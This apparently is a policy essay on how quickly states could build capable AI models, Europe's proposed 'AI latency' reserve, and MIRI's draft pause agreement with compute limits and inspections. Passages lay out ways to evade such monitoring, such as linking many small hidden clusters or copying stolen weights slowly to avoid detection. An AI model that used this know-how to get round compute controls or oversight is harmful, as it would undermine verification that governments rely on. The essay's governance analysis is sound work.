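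Two months after the release, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the model was competitive with the leading models on tests that Meta had published.

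Meta took longer to catch up on outside tests. An update in July still trailed the leaders on a coding benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta's next competitive model therefore came 12 months after Llama 4 by the company's own tests and 18 months after it by an independent index.

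Meta's own account suggests that chips were not the main problem. In its announcement of Muse Spark, quoted in VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab*, Meta said that its rebuilt pre-training process could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. That is a large gain for one year, though no larger than Ho's best guess for the whole field. Some of it may have come from adopting methods that Meta's rivals were already using.

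### DeepSeek's two months, and what came before them

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on that cluster. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The state's 100,000 chips could supply the same number of chip-hours in 28 hours.

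*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, on better chips than DeepSeek's, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before DeepSeek's V3 and performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but even if V3 took three times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported, Meta would still have used nearly four times as many as DeepSeek.

The 2.8 million hours cover only the official training, not DeepSeek's earlier research or its experiments with designs, methods and data. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research computing. If V3's share was similar, the whole project used 12 to 28 million chip-hours, which would have taken 2,048 chips eight to 19 months. In that case, DeepSeek either had more chips or started the work long before the two months of official training.

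DeepSeek's next model, R1, is the best-known example of fast catching up. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, R1-Lite, 69 days after o1-preview, and the full R1 130 days after it (DeepSeek, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much computation as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

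R1 had not quite caught up, however. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined several benchmarks into one score and found R1 12 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek may also have started work on R1 before it saw OpenAI's model, because the major developers were already publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024. The work could therefore have taken longer than the 130 days between the two releases.

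DeepSeek has since lost ground to the leading American models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind them. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, the lag was about two months. In September the company released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model that DeepSeek said beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tasks, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

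An October update of that model scored 33 on a revised index in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), against 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder. The comparison is a little unfair because Muse Wonder costs nearly 12 times as much per task as the DeepSeek model. But Muse Ember, which costs a quarter as much as the DeepSeek model, also scored higher. Meta seems to have overtaken DeepSeek once it had a team that could use its chips.

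DeepSeek acts as if chips matter. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites its chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, never money. The company has now raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second funding round, according to foreign media reports cited in TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. In November the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reported that the published weights of six Chinese models, some of them DeepSeek's, contained traces of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*.

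### Tacit knowledge

Meta was paying partly for tacit knowledge. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today, define this as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people cannot pass it on through documents alone.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the difficulty to lie in producing plutonium and enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if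 design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

The usual counterexample is an American experiment in the 1960s, described in Nautilus, in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but they never had to machine the parts or make the device work, and tacit knowledge should matter most in hands-on tasks like these.

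Training a large model takes similar judgment. Engineers have to recognise early when a run is going wrong, choose the mix of data, and guess which results from small experiments will hold at a thousand times the scale. Researchers usually publish the choices that worked and little about those that failed. Meta had already built several generations of Llama models and could afford to hire almost anyone, yet its new team still took ten months after the Scale AI deal to make its first release.

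But the obstacle is probably lower for AI than for bombs. Much of what AI engineers learn ends up in code, which others can copy and run. They also get feedback sooner, since an AI team with enough chips can do hundreds of small training runs in a month, while a weapons designer might wait years for a full-scale test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a few academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months.

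The knowledge can also cost less than Meta paid for it. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, DeepSeek's team already had practice from building earlier versions of its model.

"Uninvention" is the idea that applies least well to AI. If large training runs stopped for ten years, engineers would get out of practice and some would retire. But the code, the weights and the logs of old runs would survive, and newcomers could use existing models to understand much of that material.

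### Secret methods, data and practice tasks

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek still released a rival in 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues found similar delays for the current generation of models, which carry out long tasks as agents. Open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues also report that the catch-up time has halved with each generation, but there have been only three generations, and the result depends on which model they count as the first in each one.

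DeepSeek, by contrast, published the methods that made V3 cheap. One of them, mixture of experts, saves most of the computation by sending each piece of text through only a small part of the network. A state can read about these methods, but so can the leading developers, who have more chips to use them on.

Getting text for pre-training is a modest obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A state could collect much of the text it needed from the public internet, though cleaning and selecting that text takes skill.

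Environments for post-training are harder to get. An environment is a set of practice tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or finding a document on a simulated office computer, with an automatic way to grade the result. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Training a model to reason or act as an agent takes many more chip-hours, because the model learns from its own trial and error.

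CAISI's results may show how a lack of good environments affects a developer's models. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can build practice tasks that resemble a public benchmark, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, but they cannot do this for a test they have never seen. A weaker base model could also explain the gap, and CAISI's scores do not separate the two causes.

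Commentators disagree about where Chinese developers are weakest. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, attributes the success of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to good execution in known areas such as data, tools and environments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimates that the model is about six months behind the best closed models, and closer to them in post-training than in pre-training. If Mowshowitz is right, the remaining lag comes mostly from pre-training, which has traditionally used the most chips.

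### Downloading, copying and stealing a model

Open-weight models remove most of these obstacles, because anyone who downloads one gets the product of another team's experience, data and environments. But they lag behind the leading models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and its *Open-weight models* lists separate lags for different skills. The table also includes an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder.

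| Models | Skill tested | Period | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | General capability | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight | Not specified | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 | The Decoder |
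| Open-weight | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found the model's hacking ability significantly below that of the most recent leading models. A state that wants a model for hacking should therefore expect a lag of more than four months. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) may give a different impression, but the article appeared in July, the day after Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites.

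A model that is less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

If no open-weight model is good enough, the state can try distillation, which does not take much data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computation needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. A threefold reduction would shorten the state's 145-day run to 48 days.

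Distillation seems to preserve narrow skills better than broad knowledge. One model distilled from R1 used a twenty-fifth as many weights at a time as R1 did. It scored 84 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97, but 34 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 72. This matters for breakout because a dangerous model might need only one skill.

Unlike the other shortcuts, distillation usually requires access to somebody else's service. The developer of the stronger model can restrict that access or notice unusual traffic, so a state that relied on distillation might reveal its project before its own training run began. Anthropic, for example, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

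A state could get a model faster still by stealing it. If a closed model were the size of Kimi K3, about 1,400 gigabytes, a thief with access to it could copy it out in about three hours at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, which might attract less attention, the copy would take 13 days. The state would then need software to run the model, which it might have to steal or write. It could train the stolen model further, but it would not have the team that knew how to build the next model.

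Ho doubts that innovation, copying and distillation together can make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing capacity, partly because leaders can copy too. This is a good reason to expect Chinese developers to stay behind while their chip stocks are so much smaller. It is less reassuring about breakout, because a state that needs a fixed level of capability does not have to keep up with anyone. A new published method brings it closer to that level even if the method helps the leaders more.

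### AI agents as research engineers

AI agents could do some of the work of the engineers a state cannot hire. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a month-long project that used agents, running mainly on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for research on software that simulates living cells. The project used 2,020 chip-hours on a machine with eight Nvidia A100s. The chip time cost about $4,000 and the agents' tokens about $3,300, which together is roughly a quarter of a month's pay for a junior researcher at OpenAI. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so a state could run such agents on its own chips without anyone's permission.

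The number of chips does not seem to have limited the project's speed. When the researchers logged chip use minute by minute near the end of the project, an average of only three of the eight chips were active. But people were still directing the work, and V3's training used about 1,400 times as many chip-hours. Agents that can manage small experiments may not be able to rescue a failing run on 100,000 chips, where each mistake costs far more and engineers have few earlier runs to learn from.

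In April 2026 Ho thought AI's effect on the speed of AI research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. Several generations of stronger models have come out since. Ho also pointed out that the leading companies can run more copies of better models, so AI assistance may widen their lead.

The state would have to divide its chips between agents and training. A tenth of them could run about 300 copies of Kimi K3, each able to serve many agents at once. Training on the rest would take 161 days instead of 145. This would be worthwhile if the agents saved more than 16 days of engineering work, which they probably would for a state with few experienced engineers.

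### Which obstacles add months

Assembling a capable team probably adds the most time. Meta needed ten months while offering pay that few governments could match, and xAI took 23 months to go from registering as a company to having a leading model, including building a data centre. A state whose engineers have already trained large models could skip most of that time. A state without such engineers might save some months by using agents, but nobody has yet shown how many.

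Working out a secret method adds roughly four to nine months, judging by how long open-weight developers have taken to match each new kind of model. Environments probably add a few months for skills that are hard to practise or grade. The only hint of their separate effect is that open-weight models lag two or three months further behind in hacking than in general capability, which could have other causes. Pre-training text and published methods add little.

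Some of these delays would overlap, because the state's engineers could build environments while they worked out the methods and while pre-training was running. Nearly all the delays disappear if the model the state wants is already public or the state can steal it. If the state wanted a model better than any in existence, it would have no stronger model to copy, and the size of its chip stock would matter much more.

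A state could hire people and build environments before a forbidden training run, just as it could run small experiments. This work would lengthen its breakout time, which starts when it decides to seek the model, but would give other governments more warning only if those governments were watching more than the chips.

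## Europe: a proposal to keep the ability to build a model in reserve

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes "AI latency" for Europe, meaning the capacity to produce a good-enough model quickly if it loses access to the best foreign ones. The paper wants Europe's breakout to be fast, whereas other governments wanted Iran's to take as long as possible. The idea got an early test a month after the proposal appeared on 11 May 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models.

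### The five elements

Ward-Jackson and McBride are looking for a middle course. A fully European set of chips, cloud services and models would, by one estimate, cost $300 billion and take ten years. Adopting American AI as widely as possible would be cheaper but leave Europe with nothing to fall back on. They cite Japan's nuclear position as an example of a course between the two.

The proposal would start with a coalition of willing countries, on the assumption that not all of Europe will agree. Each country would need at least one organisation able to build or adapt open models. The suggested candidates are Mistral in France, the Sovereign Tech Agency in Germany, and the AI Security Institute or the Incubator for AI in Britain. Of these, only Mistral develops large models as its business.

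The coalition would run a permanent laboratory that practised adapting the leading open-weight models through distillation and further training. Members would pool data and enough domestic computing capacity for serious pre-training. They would train engineers for every stage of the work, so that foreign suppliers were not the only ones with the expertise. Governments would buy some open-source AI and get used to switching between suppliers. Members would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or an interruption of service to critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

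The proposal does not specify how quickly the reserve should deliver a working model or how good that model must be. After declaring a crisis, the coalition might install an open-weight model it had already stored, adapt one, or train one from scratch. Installing a model takes days, while training one could take more than a year for a team that had never done it.

### What SEA-LION has produced

The proposal patterns the laboratory on SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages developed by AI Singapore, a national research programme. According to *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, SEA-LION is one of two model families that the country funded with S$70 million over two years.

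The recent versions of SEA-LION all start from models that other developers trained and published. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3, and TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) covers version 4. AI Singapore's model card *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* and the technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) document the next two.

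| Version | Starting model | Its developer | Main work of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | Meta and Google | 6 and 10 days on 64 H100s |
| 4 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | Training on 100 billion more tokens of South-East Asian text |
| 4.5 | Qwen3.6 | Alibaba | Distillation from a larger Qwen model, then merging |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3, in two sizes | Nvidia | 5 and 8 days on 32 H200s (H100s with more memory) |

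Adapting a model takes little computing time. The larger version 4.8 model took about 8,700 chip-hours, including a day of post-training, compared with 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. The adaptation raised the model's score on AI Singapore's own benchmark of regional languages from 49 to 63, with most of the gain in Burmese and Tamil, where the original model did badly. Some of the original developer's choices were harder to undo. Nemotron breaks Tamil, Lao and Khmer text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION model did, and further training does not change that.

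As a precedent for Europe, SEA-LION shows that a national team can keep adapting new models and can change suppliers, from Meta to Alibaba to Nvidia, but not that the team could train a comparable model if everyone else stopped publishing theirs. Versions 4.5 and 4.8 were each adapted from one model and also learned from a larger one by the same developer. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan, a senior minister of state in Singapore, calls SEA-LION "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

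Anyone who switches models in a hurry may also have to do the safety tuning themselves. IMDA lists safety tuning among SEA-LION's features, but AI Singapore states in the model card for version 4.5 that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to users.

### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days later (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

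Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Nolan also reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool its computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This group is close to the coalition that Ward-Jackson and McBride had in mind.

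The order would have met the proposal's first condition for a crisis, sudden export restrictions. Adapting the larger SEA-LION model took about nine days of computing, so a European laboratory that worked as fast would have had ten days left for everything else, including getting the members to agree there was a crisis. Training a new model would have taken far too long, since pre-training alone took 54 days for DeepSeek-V3. In a short interruption, only a model that is already installed, or nearly so, would be a useful reserve.

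Europeans hardly needed such a reserve in June, because the order covered only two models and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or those of other American companies. A reserve would matter more if Washington cut off all American models at once, or cut off access for much longer.

Ward-Jackson and McBride also expect AI latency to deter others from cutting Europe off. The US action in June is a poor example of this. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. A European reserve could have reduced the damage, but it could not have deterred the US, which gave little thought to how Europe would be affected.

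### Good enough for what?

Open-weight models lag several months behind the best closed ones, and the gap is wider in hacking than in general capability. Switching to a model half a year older would make little difference to a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes, but it could do serious harm to a team defending a power grid against attackers who have the latest models.

Europeans are divided along similar lines. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Nolan's readers that in drones and cyber security, the side with the most capable models wins. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of racing, and preferred smaller, more efficient models. Both could be right about different uses, so a coalition would have to decide which services its reserve was for.

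Europe would also need enough chips to run the model. Leicht's mid-2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* points out that a country can fill a gas store before the winter but cannot stockpile AI output. When the supply stops, the loss is immediate. The proposal emphasises the ability to build a model, but in the first weeks of a crisis the shortage might well be of inference capacity.

### Europe's chips and Mistral

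The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. Europe shares the rest with the Gulf states, Japan and all other countries. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht expected the EU's planned "gigafactories" (large AI data centres) and France's own projects to make up perhaps 2 per cent of world supply once they opened.

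Two per cent would still be about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's share is right. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in four days and one the size of Grok 4's in a month. A run of the size the trend predicts for December 2026 would take ten months. In practice the chips would be at several sites and busy with other work, so the runs would take longer. If Europe builds what it has planned, it should still have enough computing power for a sub-frontier model, though not for a leading one.

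But it may not control all of that capacity. Non-EU providers supply about 70 per cent of the EU's cloud computing. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed nine days before the shutdown, is meant to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. But Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. An order from Washington might stop an American-run data centre in Germany from serving Germans.

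Europe also could not wait until a crisis to build data centres. In the Carnegie Endowment's comparison of countries, Germany has the longest timelines for large data-centre projects. Finland is among the most competitive, so the coalition could put shared chips there in advance.

Mistral is the obvious choice to train a new European model. It lags behind its American rivals, and in June it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that top researchers will not join companies like Mistral because they see these companies as failed players. This would be a serious problem for a project meant to reach the frontier, but it matters less for a reserve, which mainly needs engineers who, like Mistral's, have trained large models before.

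### Whether the weights would still be there

Open-weight models that Europe had already downloaded would keep working whatever their developers did next. Storing them costs almost nothing, so a coalition could keep all the best ones tested and ready to install.

But a stored model falls further behind the frontier over time. If developers stopped publishing weights today, a model four months behind would be 16 months behind in a year, assuming the frontier kept moving at the same pace. To do better, Europe would have to train its own models, and it could not distil them from American ones if it had lost access to those too. Europe would therefore need pre-training capacity to guard against a long interruption, though stored weights could cover a short one.

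Nobody knows whether developers will keep publishing open-weight models. Many of the best ones are Chinese, so a reserve built on them would protect Europe from US restrictions but make it dependent on China. Nvidia's models, which SEA-LION has moved to, are an American alternative, but a US government willing to restrict Fable 5 might also restrict future open-weight releases.

### Do data centres bring leverage?

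Leicht is sceptical of national data centres in general. A country might want enough chips to run a few sensitive services, run all the AI its people use, train specialised models, or train frontier models. Most of the national projects planned in 2025 would have had between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and Leicht thought few were designed for any of these purposes.

A European reserve of chips would give Europe little leverage over others. A major oil producer in the 2010s controlled around 5 per cent of world output. The United Arab Emirates might reach 5 to 10 per cent of the world's AI computing in the best case, but Europe's 2 per cent is too little to influence prices or supply. Chips also wear out, and Europe would have to buy the replacements abroad. These limits are a weaker argument against having a reserve at all, because a reserve for sensitive services has the kind of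 clear purpose that Leicht finds missing elsewhere.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years, 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power to achieve real independence. Leicht admits that the chip and data centre numbers could be far off. The United States would probably try to persuade individual members to leave the coalition. For a country that wants sovereignty, Leicht calls anything less than competing at the frontier "sovereignty theatre". Singapore's S$70 million programme cost roughly a ten-thousandth of the $500 billion estimate.

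Ward-Jackson replied in *The Future's Not Set* that middle powers should first try to bargain for access. Together they control several things AI depends on, including South Korea's advanced memory chips and the advanced chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Ward-Jackson concedes that ASML has brought almost no leverage so far, because the United States can retaliate in trade, finance and security. A coalition might do better, and if it fell apart, the attempt would have cost far less than $500 billion. The reply does not mention AI latency, although Ward-Jackson had proposed it only weeks earlier.

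*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, answers the doubts about data centres more directly. It advises middle powers to host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, rather than develop frontier models themselves. Leicht also considers access deals the best option while they remain possible, and the Commission's action plan of July 2026 seeks secure access to advanced systems, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But a company's government may forbid it from providing the access it promised. Anthropic's customers lost the models in June despite having contracts.

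### How a reserve could look from outside

A country that hosts foreign chips could also seize them. Leicht considers this option for countries such as the Emirates, which could change sides in a conflict between the United States and China and take perhaps two million H100-equivalents with them. A cautious American planner would therefore count hosted chips toward the host's potential compute stock.

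A European reserve would add experienced engineers, training data, stored models and an agreed plan to build a "full-scale general-purpose model" in a crisis. A state preparing for a breakout would want the same things. HCSS's *Shields and Spears* (2026) warns that even discussing a latent Polish or German nuclear weapons programme would create pressure to escalate. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that a rival close to superintelligence could create an opening for a preventive strike.

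It is hard to imagine anyone attacking Europe over 2 per cent of the world's chips and a model that is behind the frontier. Adaptation on SEA-LION's scale would fall well below the level of compute at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. The further pre-training of the larger version 4.8 model took roughly 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of that level, assuming about six operations per active weight for each token.

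The fear would be more plausible if the United States and China had agreed to stop training stronger models. Within a month, Europe's 460,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, which is 500 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Such an agreement might even lead Europe to carry out the plan, because if American companies responded by withdrawing their best models, Europe would lose access to them, and the reserve is meant for that kind of crisis.

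Europe could make the reserve less alarming by limiting it to stored models and the chips to run them, but it would then fall further behind during a long interruption. Alternatively, it could keep the ability to pre-train and let foreign inspectors monitor the chips.

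## Two proposed AI pauses designed around breakout time

A European reserve is useful only if Europe can build a model quickly, but an agreement to pause AI development needs breakouts to be slow enough for its members to notice and stop them before they succeed. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of such an agreement. It sets limits on training and chips, and the breakout time follows from those limits. An essay published on the forum LessWrong in September 2026 instead starts with a chosen breakout time and considers which models and chips the world could keep.

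### What the cap on chips buys

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be limited to 10^23 FLOP, since the weights of many powerful models are already public. Within 120 days, members would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a monitored facility. The owners could keep using these chips for permitted work, such as running existing models.

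The cap of 16 chips is meant to keep training within the limits even where nobody is inspecting. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a lower numerical precision that doubles the chip's peak speed. The table applies both sets of assumptions to all three limits.

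| Limit in the draft | FLOP | 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation | 16 H100s on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 18 days | 7 days |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10^23 | 6 months | 73 days |
| Ban on new training runs | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |

A hidden cluster of this size could pass the monitoring threshold within weeks, but it would need years to reach the ban threshold, and a training run at that threshold would be smaller than those many developers have already completed. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take the cluster 29 years.

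The draft is weaker against post-training. A group could download an open-weight model small enough for its 16 chips and reach the 10^23 limit in six months, or in about two years if it used reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation. It is unknown whether that much post-training would make the model dangerous. The draft also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster to that of 16 H100s, which makes the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, harder to use in secret. A group could not get around this limit by buying slower chips with more memory.

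Someone could instead set up many small clusters. Fifty clusters of 16 chips would finish 10^24 FLOP in 36 days if they could train together without losing speed. At present they would lose a great deal of speed, because training needs much faster connections than ordinary internet lines provide. The draft treats chips as a single cluster if their owner links them at more than 25 gigabits per second or networks them to share a workload. It would also ban research on training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and say the cap might still have to be lowered to eight chips.

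### Why the draft keeps the chips

The cap has no effect on the far larger number of chips in monitored facilities. A state with 100,000 of them could expel the inspectors and pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if existing chips remain, a country that decided to break the agreement might succeed before others could stop it. If members instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the means to create superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

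Scher and colleagues do not derive the figure of a decade, and it depends on dismantling the chip factories too. If only the chips were removed, a state would have to wait for new ones and then for a data centre, and xAI fitted one out in four months. If the factories were gone as well, a decade seems plausible for most countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and it relies on machines that only ASML can build. China would probably need less time, since it already has its own chip industry.

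Scher and colleagues keep the chips partly because existing AI is useful and partly because governments would be more likely to accept an agreement that let them use it. Access to chips would also give other countries a reason to join. They think a longer breakout time is not clearly worth giving up these benefits, and are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Their draft therefore depends on other governments responding quickly to a breakout.

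Some of its provisions would slow an open breakout. Inspectors could require connections between chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one with current methods, so a state would have to rewire its data centres first. The coalition could limit how many new chips factories make each year. It would also gather chips at fewer sites, where other countries could more easily watch and disable them. Chips that inspectors could switch off remotely would help more, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ones that could withstand tampering by a capable state. Until then, disabling a data centre would mean sabotage, seizure or an air strike, all of which the draft allows as a last resort.

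Under the formal procedure, a government has five days to answer an accusation, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the coalition's Executive Council calls for an inspection. Although this is fast by diplomatic standards, these steps could take six days even if the council decided immediately, which is long enough for 100,000 chips to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. The council would also begin with only two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection only if both agreed, so each could veto inspections on its own territory.

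For this reason the draft has each of them keep its own intelligence effort and lets them act without waiting in an emergency. But if China broke out, the final safeguard would be an American attack on Chinese data centres. The agreement's strength depends on Chinese leaders believing that an American president would order this attack, and they might doubt it.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, an option between monitoring existing chips and destroying them. Rivals could easily check compliance because the most advanced chips come from a few dozen large and fragile factories. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips.

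That is true only if the world does not yet have enough chips to train a dangerous model. The paper, published in July 2025, projected that the amount of AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. If Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's share is right, the world had about 23 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A moratorium would leave these in place for the few years that AI chips usually last. The draft agreement, written four months after the paper by the same three researchers and a fourth, argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so tracking only new ones would not be enough.

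### Stopping research

Better methods would gradually make any fixed limit on chips less effective. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the coalition would have to lower the size at which it monitors clusters at the same rate to keep the same protection. The cap of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

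The same arithmetic applies to decommissioning. Threefold annual gains compound to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. A training run on the trend line for December 2026, which would take 100,000 chips four years with today's methods, would then take 16 chips five months. Progress would probably be slower in a world with few chips for experiments, but destroying the chips would still not delay such a run by a decade unless most research stopped too.

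The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Developers of models above the monitoring threshold could use only techniques on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method in their code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

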